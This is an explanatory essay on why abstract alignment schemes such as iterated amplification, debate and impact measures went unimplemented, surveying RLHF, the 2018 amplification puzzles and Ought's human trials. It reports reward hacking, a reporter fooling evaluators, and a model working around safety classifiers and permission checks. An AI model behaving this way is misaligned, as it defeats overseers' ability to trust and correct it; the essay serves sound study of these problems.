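# Why iterated amplification, impact measures and other abstract alignment schemes went unimplemented

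## What were these schemes, and what counts as implementing one?

Iterated amplification, debate and impact measures are alignment schemes, which are general procedures for making an AI system pursue what its designers or users want. Researchers at OpenAI, DeepMind and a few smaller groups proposed these and several related schemes between about 2016 and 2021. The proposals were abstract in that they described how one might train almost any sufficiently capable system, and the accompanying experiments were small. None of the schemes became a standard part of how companies train the systems they sell.

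There are four possible explanations for why these schemes went unimplemented. Critics may have refuted them, the schemes may have cost too much or needed models that did not yet exist, or AI may have developed in a way that removed the problem they addressed. Choosing among these explanations requires some background on how developers train AI systems and a fixed definition of "implemented".

### Training by reward and by human ratings

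Most of the schemes start from reinforcement learning. A program, called an agent, takes an action, observes the result and receives a number, called the reward. Training makes actions that led to more reward more likely. In a game, the score can serve as the reward. *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (Leike, Krueger and colleagues, 2018) points out that most useful work has no score, and that the objective of answering emails or running a business exists only in the user's intentions. For such work, someone must either write a reward function by hand or get one from people's judgments.

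Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) gets it from people's judgments. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) sets out the usual recipe in three steps. Developers first train a language model to answer questions, where before it could only continue a text. Next they collect comparisons, in which people see alternative answers and pick the better one, and they train a second model, the reward model, to predict those choices. Finally they use reinforcement learning to make the language model produce answers that the reward model scores highly. The standard formula for the second step, the Bradley–Terry model, gives each answer *x* a score *r(x)* and sets the probability that a person prefers answer A to answer B at

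1 / (1 + e^(−(r(A) − r(B)))).

Equal scores predict an even split among raters, and a two-point lead for A predicts that about 88 percent will prefer it. The reward model replaces the raters during most of the training, so the amount of human labour can be small. In *Deep reinforcement learning from human preferences* (2017), an early demonstration of the technique, 5,000 labels took about five hours of work, which would cost about $36 at the US minimum wage.

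The learned reward is only a proxy for what people want, and an agent can learn to exploit the difference. Leike and colleagues reproduce a result by Ibarz and others, who froze a trained reward model for an Atari game and used it to train a new agent. The reward the model assigned kept rising, but the agent's actual game score collapsed. If people keep giving feedback during training, they can penalize each loophole as the agent finds it, but only when they can recognize it as a loophole.

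### The two gaps

Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei (2018), in *Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts*, call some tasks "beyond human scale", such as economic policy and the security of a large computer network. No single person can perform these tasks, or take in enough information to judge how well an AI system performs them. People can usually rate some short-term substitute, such as how satisfied users say they are, but a system that optimizes hard for reported satisfaction may manipulate its users into giving high ratings.

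*AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) orders tasks by difficulty. People can demonstrate some tasks. They can judge others without being able to perform them, such as a backflip by a simulated robot. In still harder cases, answers have flaws too subtle for the judge to notice, so human ratings reward whatever looks right.

The second gap concerns what a reward leaves out. Amodei, Olah and colleagues (2016), in *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, imagine a robot whose reward depends only on moving a box across a room. If a vase of water stands in the way, the robot will probably knock it over, because the direct route is faster and the reward has no term for vases, so even the smallest gain in speed justifies breaking one. The designer can add a penalty for broken vases, but the room also has electrical sockets and walls, and nobody can list everything worth sparing. *AI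 Safety Gridworlds* (2017), which presents a set of miniature test environments, describes such lists as laborious to write and brittle.

These are different problems. Anyone watching the robot would object to the broken vase, but nobody wrote that objection down beforehand. A good enough method of learning from human ratings might therefore solve the second problem but not the first. Leike and colleagues hoped for something close to this in 2018. They expected an accurate reward model to learn people's dislike of side effects along with their other preferences, so that side effects and similar design problems "should disappear".

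### What the schemes propose

Three of the proposals address work that people cannot judge. In iterated amplification, a person answers a hard question by giving subquestions to several copies of the current model. The model then learns to give the combined answer directly, and the process repeats with the improved model. In debate, two models argue for opposing answers before a human judge. The scheme depends on the claim that lying in such a debate is harder than refuting a lie. Recursive reward modelling keeps ordinary human ratings but gives the rater AI assistants trained on narrower tasks. For example, someone rating a machine-written fantasy novel could use a plot summary and a check of the characters' development. Leike and colleagues, who proposed recursive reward modelling, class it as a form of iterated amplification.

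Impact measures address what the reward omits. They score how much an action changes the world, or what can still be done in it, and subtract that score from the reward. Turner and Multicore's *Impact Regularization* describes two main versions: relative reachability, which penalizes an agent for losing the ability to reach other states of the world, and attainable utility preservation (AUP), which penalizes it for changing how well it could pursue a set of other goals.

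Quantilizers leave the reward unchanged and limit how hard the system optimizes it. A quantilizer picks at random from the best-scoring fraction, perhaps the top one percent, of the actions that a trusted source such as a human operator might have taken, instead of searching for the single best-scoring action. The idea is that a flawed reward is most likely to mislead at the extremes, where very unusual actions receive very high scores.

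### Judging a scheme on paper

The systems that most worried these researchers did not exist, so they did much of their evaluation by argument. *Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021), a report for the nonprofit Alignment Research Center, describes the most explicit protocol for this, called builder-breaker review. A builder proposes a training procedure, and a breaker describes a concrete situation in which it would produce a bad system. The builder may reply that the situation is incoherent or could not arise. If the reply fails, the builder has to propose something else.

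The running example is an AI system that guards a diamond in a vault. A model predicts what the security camera will show after each possible plan, and people approve the plans whose predicted video looks good. But a plan might swap the diamond for a fake that looks perfect on camera. The builder first proposes training an extra component, the reporter, to answer questions such as whether the diamond is still there. Training uses only cases simple enough for people to be sure of the answer, in the hope that honest answers will carry over to harder cases. The breaker points out that the reporter could instead learn to predict what a human viewer would believe. That prediction matches the truth on every training example, so training wouldn't rule it out. The builder loses the round because such a reporter will say the diamond is safe when a plan fools the viewer.

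Under the worst-case standard, a scheme is inadequate if there is any plausible case in which it fails, so the breaker did not have to show that the failure was likely. Christiano's own version, in *My research methodology*, is to discard a scheme if he can tell a plausible story in which it is uncompetitive or produces a system that strategically deceives its operators and resists correction. He put the chance of finding a scheme that survives this test at 25 to 50 percent. The main reason for such a strict rule, according to the report on the vault, is that a method suited to human-level systems might break down soon afterwards and leave too little time to find another. The rule is also practical, because it is quicker to think of one way a procedure could fail than to work out how it will usually behave.

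*Builder/Breaker for Deconfusion* adds that a safety plan should rest on few assumptions, because each one is another way for the plan to fail, and that the game gradually shows which kinds of plan will not work. But a long enough series of speculative dangers may lead researchers to odd designs that no practical developer needs.

Failing the worst-case test does not by itself explain why amplification and debate went unused, because training on human feedback failed the same test and still became the industry's standard method. It is the first scheme Christiano rules out in *My research methodology*, because an AI system might find plans that deceive its human evaluators through what they see on camera. He thought this likely to happen eventually, though far from certain. OpenAI later made human feedback central to the training of InstructGPT, in 2022, and then ChatGPT.

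*An overview of 11 proposals for building safe advanced AI* (Hubinger, 2020) divides competitiveness, the other condition in Christiano's rule, into two parts. A scheme has training competitiveness if a team with a reasonable lead over its rivals could use it without losing that lead. It has performance competitiveness if the finished system would do the jobs people want advanced AI to do. Amplification might be competitive in training but not in performance. Hubinger thought imitating human language would probably be an efficient way to learn general decision-making, though a poor way to learn fine motor control. But the finished system could do only what people can achieve by breaking problems into parts, so it would fall short if some problems need a flash of insight that no team of helpers can reproduce.

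In their report on the vault, Christiano and colleagues set a tighter limit, saying that a competitive solution should need only slightly more computation than training the unsafe alternative. All these definitions reflect a commercial concern. Leike and colleagues observe that if aligned systems cost more or perform worse, developers have an incentive to build unaligned ones.

### Degrees of implementation

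Whether anyone "implemented" a scheme depends on what the word covers, and four degrees are worth separating.

The lowest is a toy demonstration, which shows that the procedure runs in a setting where researchers already know the right answers. Irving and colleagues tried debate on images of handwritten digits. The judge, a simple image classifier, saw only a few pixels chosen by two competing programs. With six pixels, debate raised its accuracy from 59.4 to 88.9 percent. Christiano and colleagues tried amplification on five algorithmic puzzles, with a hand-written program in place of the human expert, and said the results gave no evidence about whether people can break real tasks into parts. *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022) recounts that AUP was first tested in similarly simple environments.

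A research trial on a language model is a stronger test, because the questions and answers are in ordinary language and people can take part, but nobody outside the laboratory depends on the outcome. The next level is use in training or running a deployed product. A method that starts with simple tests can still reach products. RLHF began with games and simulated robots in 2017, moved on to summarizing text, and was used in products within about five years.

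The remaining degree, where developers keep an idea but drop its formalism, is harder to establish. A company might instruct its model in writing to avoid irreversible actions without ever computing an impact penalty, or let a model point out flaws to human raters without repeating the process as recursive reward modelling requires. But resemblance alone does not show that a practice came from one of these schemes. Someone who had never heard of impact measures could easily decide that a software agent should not delete files.

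A scheme counts as unimplemented if no developer has used it to train or run a deployed product, even if researchers tested it in the laboratory or developers used its underlying idea in another form. The public evidence is suggestive but thin. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* divides the later stages of language-model training into instruction tuning, tuning on human preferences, and reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable answers. It lists neither amplification nor impact penalties among these stages. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for its models Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 mentions crowd workers who select preferred answers, and describes the later training as aimed at the values in a written constitution. But it covers the whole training process in only a few paragraphs, so it could omit a method that is in use.

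### Four explanations and their signs

Each explanation leads one to expect something different in the record.

| Explanation | Claim | What one would expect to observe |
|---|---|---|
| Refuted | The objections were right | Proponents name the objection, and work does not resume |
| Costly | Rival methods were cheaper or better | Developers adopt cheaper relatives of the scheme |
| Premature | The necessary models did not exist | Work resumes when models improve |
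| Overtaken | AI developed so that the problem changed | Proponents say that the problem changed |

The test for refutation is based on what proponents did, because there were many objections and the worst-case standard made them easy to produce. Refutation can be hard to separate from cost. Christiano's rule discards a scheme for being uncompetitive as readily as for being unsafe, so a successful "refutation" may be an argument about what computing would cost in an imagined future. It seems best to count such arguments as objections, and to reserve "costly" for cases in which developers had an actual rival method that was cheaper or worked better.

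Prematurity is the easiest of the four explanations to check because it depends on when models became capable enough. *AI safety via debate* (2018) used images in its experiments because open-ended dialogue models were still far from human performance. OpenAI's *Learning complex goals with iterated amplification* (2018) says that tasks beyond human scale were too hard for a prototype and that experiments with real people would come later. The explanation is considerably stronger if researchers returned to these schemes once language models could follow a complicated argument, and doubtful if they did not.

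Claims that later developments made a scheme unnecessary need the most suspicion, because a researcher who has lost interest in a problem may sincerely come to believe that it has gone away. Such testimony should be checked against how current systems behave. In the same system card, Anthropic reports rare cases in which Mythos 5.1 worked around safety classifiers or broken permission checks, apparently to finish the user's task. This is not identical to a robot breaking a vase in its path, but in both cases the system pursues its task at the expense of something else its designers cared about. Anyone who claims that AI's development removed the side-effects problem therefore needs to specify which part it removed.

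Several explanations can apply to one scheme. A procedure that calls on many copies of a strong model for every training example is premature while no strong model exists, and may require too much compute once one does. Amplification and impact measures need not have gone unimplemented for the same reason, since they addressed different problems. Research also sometimes stops for reasons outside all four explanations, as when a small team breaks up and nobody else takes over the work.

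## How was amplification meant to work, and what was tried?

Christiano and colleagues give the example of a city that wants an AI system to judge which of two transit designs is better. A model trained on human verdicts will copy human mistakes, while training on results means waiting ten years for each new data point. A planner who cannot judge a whole design can still ask how useful it would be, what it would cost and what might go wrong. Each question can be split further, down to the reliability of particular routes or the interest rate on the debt. Combining the answers takes value judgments, such as which risks the city should accept. Iterated amplification trains a model on the planner's way of splitting questions and combining answers, in the hope that the model will absorb those value judgments as it becomes more capable.

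### The training procedure

Amplify(H, X) is a system in which a human expert, H, works with several copies of the model being trained, X. H asks X subquestions one at a time and writes an answer after seeing the replies. Distillation then trains X to give that answer directly, which makes the next round stronger because H has better assistants.

Training a neural network takes far more examples than a person could supply. Christiano and colleagues therefore add a second model, H′, which learns to imitate H's part of the work. H′ doesn't need to solve whole problems. It only has to predict which subquestion H would ask next and how H would combine the replies, and it can learn this from much less data. Four processes run at the same time:

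1. The system draws a question, H answers it with help from X, and the system records every subquestion, every reply and the final answer.
2. H′ trains on these records to predict H's decisions.
3. The system draws many more questions, H′ and X answer them together, and the system stores each question with its answer.
4. X trains on the stored pairs, learning to predict the answer from the question alone.

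At first X answers at random, so H gets nonsense back and can answer only the questions that need no help. X learns to copy those simple answers. H can then use them to answer slightly harder questions, X learns those in turn, and so on. H′ needs fresh records throughout, because H responds differently to useful replies than to nonsense. The composite system stays a little ahead of X, which keeps learning to match it. If all goes well, X ends up approximating the answers of an enormous team of copies of H, although it may compute them quite differently.

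Ajeya Cotra's summary of the scheme, *Iterated Distillation and Amplification* (2018), compares it to AlphaGo Zero, DeepMind's Go-playing program. In AlphaGo Zero, a network suggests moves, and a slow search runs the network many times to find better ones, which is the amplification step. The network then learns to predict the search's choices, which is the distillation step. Because a game of Go has a winner, AlphaGo Zero has an outside check on whether it is improving. Amplification has no such check, and its only standard for a good answer is how H combines the smaller answers.

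### A worked example

One of the puzzles in the 2018 experiment concerns permutations. A permutation σ of the numbers 1 to 64 is a fixed shuffle that sends each number to a position of its own. The question is where a number x ends up after k shuffles, written σ^k(x). H can look up the result of a single shuffle and always gets the correct answer. For longer sequences, H follows two rules, one for even exponents and one for odd:

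σ^(2k)(x) = σ^k(σ^k(x))

σ^(2k+1)(x) = σ(σ^k(σ^k(x)))

To find where x lands after 64 shuffles, H first asks X where x lands after 32. If X answers 17, H then asks where 17 lands after 32 shuffles, and X's reply is the final answer. This example uses 64 because it halves evenly, but the experiment used at most 63 shuffles.

Someone answering a question about 64 shuffles entirely by hand would split it into two questions about 32, then keep halving until each question covered a single shuffle. This would take six levels of splitting and 64 lookups. To produce a training example from the same question, H′ splits it only once, and X answers both halves from what it has already learned. An example about four shuffles also takes two calls to X, so the computation per example barely grows as the questions get harder.

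The drawback is that X has to learn the levels in order. H can handle two or three shuffles by lookup alone, so X masters those first, then four to seven, then eight to fifteen, and so on. Errors also build up, since the composite system needs both of X's replies to be right. If X answered questions about 32 shuffles correctly 98 percent of the time, and its errors were independent, the composite system would answer questions about 64 shuffles correctly only about 96 percent of the time. High accuracy on long sequences therefore requires nearly perfect accuracy on short ones.

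### The safety argument

The case for safety is a sketch of a proof by induction. It starts with a person whose aims we trust and a first model that imitates that person. Each later model learns from the person working with copies of the previous model. If amplifying an aligned model always gives an aligned composite system, and distilling an aligned system always gives an aligned model, then every model in the series is aligned, however capable it becomes.

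Both steps have to preserve alignment. In distillation, the fast new model must behave as the slow system would, without acquiring aims of its own. In amplification, a system built from many aligned parts must itself be aligned. Cotra lists both conditions as necessary but probably not sufficient. For capability, she adds that at least some people, given enough time and assistants, must be able to work their way up to solving any problem that an arbitrarily intelligent system could solve.

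*Paul's research agenda FAQ*, which Christiano endorsed as a reasonable account of his views, gives an example of how amplification could go wrong. An operator wants to increase YouTube's revenue. One group of assistants proposes raising the number of views as a subgoal. A second group, which does not know what the subgoal is for, raises the number by counting every view three times. Every assistant meant well, but the system as a whole worked against its operator. According to the FAQ, how to amplify a system's abilities without introducing such behaviour was still an open question, and much of the criticism of the scheme focused on this problem.

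According to the FAQ, most of the assurance of safety in distillation was to come from reinforcement learning, with the amplified system as supervisor. Contrary to a common misreading, Christiano did not mean to rely on each model faithfully imitating the last, since a hundred rounds of slightly imperfect imitation could lose a good deal. Imitation was there mainly to get each new model started. As a deterrent, the supervisor would question the new model at random intervals and at length about the reasons for its actions, and penalize it severely for anything subversive. The new model would be stronger than its predecessor but weaker than the amplified version of that predecessor, so the supervisor would always have the advantage.

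### The 2018 experiment

A hand-written program played H in all five puzzles. In each puzzle, X was given a large set of facts, such as a complete permutation or a map of connected points, and had to answer questions about it. The program received only the facts it looked up.

| Puzzle | Question | How the program split it | Calls to the program |
|---|---|---|---|
| Permutation powering | Where does x land after k shuffles? | Ask twice about half as many shuffles | 7,000 |
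| Sequential assignments | What is the value of a variable defined in terms of two others? | Look up the definition, then evaluate the two others | 6,000 |
| Wildcard search | What do a function's values add up to, over all inputs that fit a partly blank pattern? | Fill the first blank with 0, then with 1, and add the results | 10,000 |
| Union find | Which label belongs to the group of connected points containing x? | Find a point on the way to the labelled one, then ask about that point | 20,000 |
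| Shortest path | How far is it from x to y? | Find the first step, ask for the distance from there, and add one | 24,000 |

Amplification can work by improving a guess as well as by dividing a question, and the shortest-path program does both. To find the first step, it asks X for a suggestion and gets a second candidate, either from X again or by picking a neighbouring point at random. If both are valid, it keeps the one closer to the destination. Christiano and colleagues stress that collaboration does not have to be efficient, since ten copies of X that together do 10 percent better than one copy still give X something to learn from.

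For comparison, they trained the same kind of model directly on the correct answers. Amplification solved all five puzzles and was at worst modestly slower than direct training. Direct training needed tens of millions of correct answers, which would be too expensive if an expert had to supply them. Amplification used its expert, the program, between 6,000 and 24,000 times per puzzle.

The thousandfold saving is in the expert's labour. X trained on a vast number of question-and-answer pairs, which H′ and X generated themselves. Generating each pair took between three and ten calls to both models, and X trained on it about ten times before the system discarded it, so generating the pairs roughly doubled the computation per question. The saving in labour might be smaller outside puzzles. Christiano and colleagues expected realistic tasks to require many more records of the expert's decisions,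 because predicting what a person would ask might take a high-quality language model.

The experiment did show that training was stable on these puzzles, which had been in serious doubt. X learned from a target that moved whenever X changed, with no outside measure of success, so the training could easily have drifted or collapsed.

Christiano and colleagues acknowledge four simplifications, which leave most of the scheme untested. One is that they used a program in place of a person, so they did not test whether a model could learn to imitate people as they split up real tasks. They also chose puzzles with known answers, which made scoring easy, but the scheme is meant for tasks without them. The questions came from a ready-made collection that already covered every subquestion the program might ask. For a real task, the designer would have to build that collection.

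The remaining simplification, and the most important for safety, was that X learned only by imitation, whereas Christiano and colleagues expected many important applications to use the composite system as a source of rewards. The experiment also had no equivalent of the audits described in the FAQ. The program had no values to pass on, and a wrong answer about a permutation is only a mistake, so the puzzles could not have revealed a failure to preserve alignment.

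### Ought's trials with people

Ought, a nonprofit research group, studied whether people can split up real tasks. The hypothesis, called factored cognition, is that people can divide hard thinking into small pieces, each done by someone who sees little of the whole. Ought used people throughout because language models were not yet good enough. When it trained GPT-2, a 2019 language model, to break estimation problems into parts, the model's steps matched human ones only 15 percent of the time.

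In the earliest, exploratory trials, Ought (2018) ran seven one-hour online sessions, each with seven to ten participants from OpenAI and similar organizations. In six of them, participants worked on reading-comprehension questions from the SAT, the American college admissions test, usually with 90 seconds for each piece of work. A question that takes one person five to ten minutes took at least one or two hours this way, and the groups finished only a few. Ought judged factored cognition "neither surprisingly easy nor surprisingly hard" and thought its participants could learn to solve such questions reliably with more time and practice.

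This overhead is probably larger than amplification would require. Under amplification, X answers the subquestions directly, so each training example needs only one split. Ought's participants had no trained model to call on, so they had to work through the tree to the bottom. To address this, Ought introduced "oracles", participants with full background information who answered the less interesting subquestions directly, roughly as X does in training.

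Ought also tried a looser format, in which people worked on programming puzzles in relay, each spending ten minutes and then leaving notes for the next. Ninety-eight people signed up, made 281 attempts at 40 problems, and solved four. The participants may partly explain this result, since some could not have solved such problems alone and some introduced bugs that their successors failed to notice. The later write-up, *Solving math problems by relay*, reports that the method was less efficient than having one person do all the work. In the discussion below it, the organizer says there is little to conclude about the larger question, since the failures might have come from the choice of problems, the teams or the software.

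In March 2019 Ought switched its participants from splitting up the work of answering a question to splitting up the work of checking an answer. Ought's *What we do and why* (2019) gives several reasons for the switch. Checking is often easier than solving, as with a Sudoku. If an expert or a model can already produce good answers, there is no need to reproduce its ability piece by piece. And a method for checking answers supplies a reward for training, whereas a set of worked examples shows only what good behaviour looks like.

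In the new experiments, a judge had to decide what a music critic thought of an album but could read at most 650 characters, too few for the whole review. Two experts had read all of it. One gave an honest answer and the other gave a plausible false one. The judge could ask up to six questions before choosing, and each question started a new contest, in which a different judge chose between an honest and a dishonest reply. The experts could not misquote the review, so every chain of questions could end in something checkable.

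Ought reported that it had not yet shown the method to work reliably. It had hoped players would discover good strategies through competition, but many of their tactics suited only this game. Even skilled players misread things, so each judgment needed several people. The trees also grew too large. In an extreme case, 22 people completed 195 assignments on 42 subquestions over more than two months without reaching a verdict on the original question.

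To get games to finish, Ought had the two experts agree on a single branch to contest and concede the rest. This brought the method close to debate, which also follows only one path through the possible arguments. Beth Barnes, who ran debate experiments with people at OpenAI, told Daniel Filan in an interview that debate was more practical. A tree with 30 questions needs 30 different people, because nobody is allowed to know the wider context, while a debate needs two debaters and a judge.

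### Judging arguments one step at a time

For its next experiment, Ought (2020) dropped the interactive game and tested fixed arguments about 51 film reviews by Roger Ebert. For each one, an expert read the review and wrote a claim about it that was at least 90 percent likely to be true or at least 90 percent likely to be false, such as "The film takes a progressive stance on gender relations." The expert then built an argument for the claim, whether or not it was true, out of subclaims and short quotations from the review. A second expert added quotations meant to undermine each step.

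Judges saw one step at a time, without the review or the rest of the argument. Some saw the claim and its subclaims, and estimated how likely the claim was if the subclaims were true. Others saw a single subclaim with its quotations. The method accepted a claim only if every step passed.

Ought also tested shorter versions of each argument. Judges saw only the claim at depth 0 and the claim with quotations at depth 1. The full version, depth 2, included subclaims and averaged about four steps. The analysis covered 49 arguments, 24 for true claims and 25 for false ones, and used 2,722 judgments.

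To combine the judgments, Ought ranked the estimates for each step, took the one at a chosen percentile, and passed the step if that estimate exceeded a chosen threshold. It picked the percentile and threshold after seeing the data, separately for each depth, to accept as many true claims as possible while keeping more than 80 percent of accepted claims true.

| Depth | Accepted claims that were true | True claims accepted | Verdicts that were correct |
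|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (claim alone) | 100% | 8% | 55% |
| 1 (claim and quotations) | 82% | 36% | 65% |
| 2 (with subclaims) | 91% | 42% | 69% |

The depth-0 result gives a rough sense of how much the tuning contributed. Those judges had no evidence, and when Ought made participants guess, they were right about only 20 of the 51 claims. The tuned method still scored 55 percent, compared with the 51 percent it would have scored by rejecting every claim.

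At depth 2, the method wrongly accepted only one false claim, but it also rejected 14 of the 24 true ones. The tuned settings were extremely strict because they took almost the lowest estimate for each step, so one very sceptical judge could get a claim rejected. Less strict settings did worse because judges tended to believe what they read, and on average rated even most false claims as more likely true than not. Across three settings that Ought compared, 55 to 67 percent of verdicts were correct, and 60 to 90 percent of accepted claims were true.

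Amplification depends on extra levels making harder questions answerable, so the comparison between depths 1 and 2 matters most. They differed by four percentage points, or about two claims. Some depth-2 judges also saw more text, up to 600 characters rather than 400. Ought acknowledged that its results did not show whether the difference between the two depths was significant.

The individual mistakes are more informative than the averages. One false claim was that a film featured a group of high-school activists. In the supporting quotations, the critic called them "rich kids" and "brats", which sounds like teenagers but meant immature adults. Other details in the review made this clear, such as one of them having graduated from college, but they were too scattered for any 200-character quotation to convey.

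Another false claim was that the critic was glad to see a film's political message spread abroad despite a ban in China. The critic was actually glad that people would see the film's artistic treatment of history. None of the subclaims supported the part about politics, but the judges did not notice. The opposing expert could not point this out because the rules allowed only quotations, and no quotation can show that something is missing.

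Ought could fix the second of these failures by letting experts write rebuttals in their own words, as it proposed. The first is more troubling for factored cognition, because the meaning depended on the review as a whole. Some true claims failed for the same reason, for instance when a critic conveyed approval through a long description without stating it. Ought expected larger trees to capture such nuances, but it had not tested larger trees.

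Ought concluded that judging arguments step by step can separate some valid arguments from invalid ones, but that disagreement among judges made the method brittle even for arguments of one to five steps. It also noted that its own employees wrote the claims, knew the purpose of the experiment, and had been told to choose claims that suited two-level arguments. It added that the claims stayed close to the text, so the results may reveal little about questions that take longer chains of reasoning.

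These results neither refute factored cognition nor support it much. Ought hoped to move on to arguments five levels deep and to claims about whole collections of books. Evans (2020) shared the findings on the forum LessWrong in *Update on Ought's experiments on factored evaluation of arguments*. Wei Dai, another alignment researcher, later commented there that the experiments did not seem very conclusive and asked what had become of the follow-up work. By its own account, Ought had only begun to learn how to run such experiments, but it turned to building a product, the research assistant Elicit.

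## Did the objections to amplification refute it?

Critics raised four main objections to iterated amplification, and none refuted the whole scheme. Two did show limits on what it can do. Some knowledge comes from large amounts of data and does not split into small questions, and some arguments are so large that nobody can find the mistake in them. The other two objections, that errors will build up and that people cannot divide real problems into small questions, remain mostly untested. Christiano wanted a scheme that would work in every plausible case, so the limits led him to look for another one.

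### Do errors build up?

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, published a long challenge to Christiano's proposal on 19 May 2018, according to the LessWrong index page *Iterated Amplification*. He argued that a system of well-meaning parts need not be well-meaning as a whole, because an agent's good intentions can guide only what it understands. He imagined many copies of an agent that starts out knowing arithmetic, can get as far as algebra in a day, and then shuts down, and he asked whether a series of them could invent an advanced method for training neural networks. If they did so by following rules for moving symbols around, none of them would understand the method, so none could tell whether the system was using it for good or harm.

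Christiano replied that he had never assumed that aligned parts make an aligned whole. He thought misalignment comes specifically from something in the system searching hard for the wrong thing. He hoped to start with weak agents that don't do this, combine them in ways that add ability without introducing such a search, and repeat. He granted that well-meaning agents could carry out a harmful search without realizing it, and that amplification fails if they do. He thought the remaining disagreement was about how far thinking can be divided, and he wanted to settle it by experiment.

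Yudkowsky also doubted that training could copy people closely enough. If someone asks for a program that solves a Rubik's Cube, it is easy to test whether the program solves the cube, but hard to test whether it also does something else, such as using the computer's memory to send signals to a mobile phone. An exact copy of a trustworthy programmer would add no hidden function, but a copy that people merely cannot tell from the original might, because it could differ in ways they fail to notice. Exact copying may also be harder than doing better than the original. For example, it would take more skill to build a Go program that reproduces a great player's style well enough to fool a scholar than to build one that beats the player.

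Christiano agreed that exact imitation was implausible. He was relying instead on the stronger supervisor, which would have some access to the new model's reasoning, and on techniques for finding situations where that model would behave badly. He said that if either proved impossible, he would be largely convinced that his approach was doomed.

How fast errors build up depends on how the individual results are combined. If a conclusion needs 1,000 steps and each is independently right 99.9 percent of the time, the chance that all are right is about 37 percent. If the conclusion rests instead on the majority of 1,000 independent reports, the same error rate hardly matters.

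Errors may also be selected for persuasiveness rather than occurring at random. John Wentworth, an alignment researcher, pointed out in 2022 that a large enough tree will contain some helpers who return a persuasive but wrong argument, perhaps with a warning that the person at the top urgently needs to hear it. Because each helper passes on what seems convincing, the messages that reach the top may be the most persuasive of an enormous number, even if every helper meant well.

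The experiments on amplification did not settle these objections, because the 2018 puzzles involved no values and Ought's trees were small. Language models have since weakened one premise, Yudkowsky's 2018 view that faithfully imitating human behaviour was a huge demand, because they now routinely imitate human writing. But a model can write like a decent person without having that person's motives, so we can't tell from its fluency whether alignment would survive a hundred rounds of amplification.

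### Can people divide real problems?

Wentworth's main objection was that people have already tried something like amplification. A tree of helpers who each see a small part of a problem resembles a bureaucracy, and companies have strong reasons to make bureaucracies work well. Yet centuries of practice have produced no general way for people who each have part of the relevant knowledge to do as well as one person who has all of it. He gave the example of a contract drafted by a business owner, who knows what the business needs, and a lawyer, who knows the law. An owner who was also a lawyer would usually write a much better one. He had seen the same thing with product designers and programmers.

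An engineer in the same discussion explained why the gap might persist. On his projects, the best way to fix a problem with a laser was sometimes to change the software, and a problem with a chip sometimes disappeared when someone realized the customer needed something slightly different. Nobody could have found these solutions by looking only at the laser or the chip. Ten people could work on such a project if they constantly explained things to each other, but a hundred people with a tenth of the time each would have failed.

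Wentworth accepted that production lines and competitive markets divide some problems well. But he claimed that a general scheme for aligning AI has to divide nearly every problem it is used on, and that a single piece that is hard to divide could ruin the result.

Wei Dai replied that economists mostly explain the waste in large organizations by their members' conflicting interests, and that copies of one model would have no such conflict. Wentworth answered that he had worked at startups of about 20 people who shared a goal and still had plenty of trouble coordinating. Another participant described a shared house during the pandemic, where the housemates spent hours each week negotiating rules about infection risk. They eventually agreed that anyone could do as they liked and pay the house a dollar for each one-in-a-million chance of infection. The difficulty had been that nobody knew how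 much a given outing was worth to someone else, not that their interests conflicted, since they trusted each other completely. Once they set a price, they no longer needed to know.

Rohin Shah, another alignment researcher, thought that trees of models differ from offices in more than motives. Training every employee in an elaborate procedure costs more as a company grows, but developers can teach the procedure to one model and then copy that model. The trees can also be far larger than any office, since a hundred rounds in which each agent may ask two subquestions approximate an organization of 2^100 agents. Wentworth accepted the point about procedures, although he thought someone should test it on people first. He saw no reason to expect size alone to help, since bureaucracies seem to get worse as they grow.

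The comparison with offices probably sets too high a bar for amplification, since each round needs only a small improvement and small teams often do outperform individuals. But offices cannot show whether such gains would continue through many rounds, with helpers who never see the whole problem. Ought's film-review experiment gives Wentworth's objection some support, because several judgments failed when the meaning of a passage depended on the entire review. Before the programming relay, Shah had predicted that ten-minute turns would make a hard problem take more than fifty times as long, so he did not treat the relay's poor results as new evidence. The objection is a reasonable forecast, but nobody has yet tested it by trying amplification with capable models on a wide range of real tasks.

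### Knowledge with no short explanation

In *Debate update* (2020), Barnes and Christiano worked from the hypothesis that there are broadly two ways to know something, by reasoning in steps or by learning from data and generalizing. Amplification and debate are built for reasoning in steps.

Christiano's example of the second is translation. A model trained on huge quantities of text in two languages may learn to translate between them without any translated examples. The model has no short argument for its interpretation of a phrase, because the evidence is how the phrase is used across millions of sentences.

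In principle, a tree of helpers could do this learning too. One helper would ask two others what they could learn about the language from each half of the text, and they would split their halves in the same way until each helper read only a few sentences. The helpers would then have to combine their results, and a summary of half the text would have to contain whatever later helpers might need to know about both languages. Christiano concluded that these summaries would be too large for the model to memorize, and that working them out again for each new sentence would take far too much computation.

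He had discussed the example at a workshop in about 2016, when he still thought the learning might happen inside the tree. Around then he also began to think that amplification could at best supply a well-informed prior, a judgment of how plausible each hypothesis is before seeing the data, and that some other process would then update that judgment on the evidence.

Imitative generalization, which Christiano also called learning the prior, develops this idea. The system searches for a set of notes, *z*, that would help people answer questions they could not otherwise answer. For translation, the notes might be a grammar and a dictionary. Given examples of questions *xᵢ* with known answers *yᵢ*, training looks for the notes that maximize

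log P(z) + Σ log P(yᵢ | xᵢ, z).

Here P(*z*) is how plausible people find the notes on their own, and P(*yᵢ* | *xᵢ*, *z*) is how likely someone using the notes would judge the known answer to be. Together, the two terms favour notes that make sense to people and fit the data. People, or models that imitate them, then use the notes to answer new questions. Useful notes could be too long for anyone to read, so the method may still need amplification or debate to evaluate them.

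Christiano saw this as close to amplification, with similar assumptions and much the same limit on what it can do. He also said it clearly did not handle every case. Recursive reward modelling offers another way around the difficulty. People judge an action's results after the fact, so the model can use intuitions that nobody could have explained beforehand. But a group of weaker agents then has to keep a stronger one in check, which Christiano considered an additional danger.

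This objection identifies a real limit of amplification. On tasks like translation, a developer who used only explicit reasoning would build a worse system than a developer who trained a model on the data. But the objection doesn't apply to tasks that people can reason through in steps, and it gives no reason to think that an amplified system would be unsafe on those.

### Arguments whose flaw nobody can find

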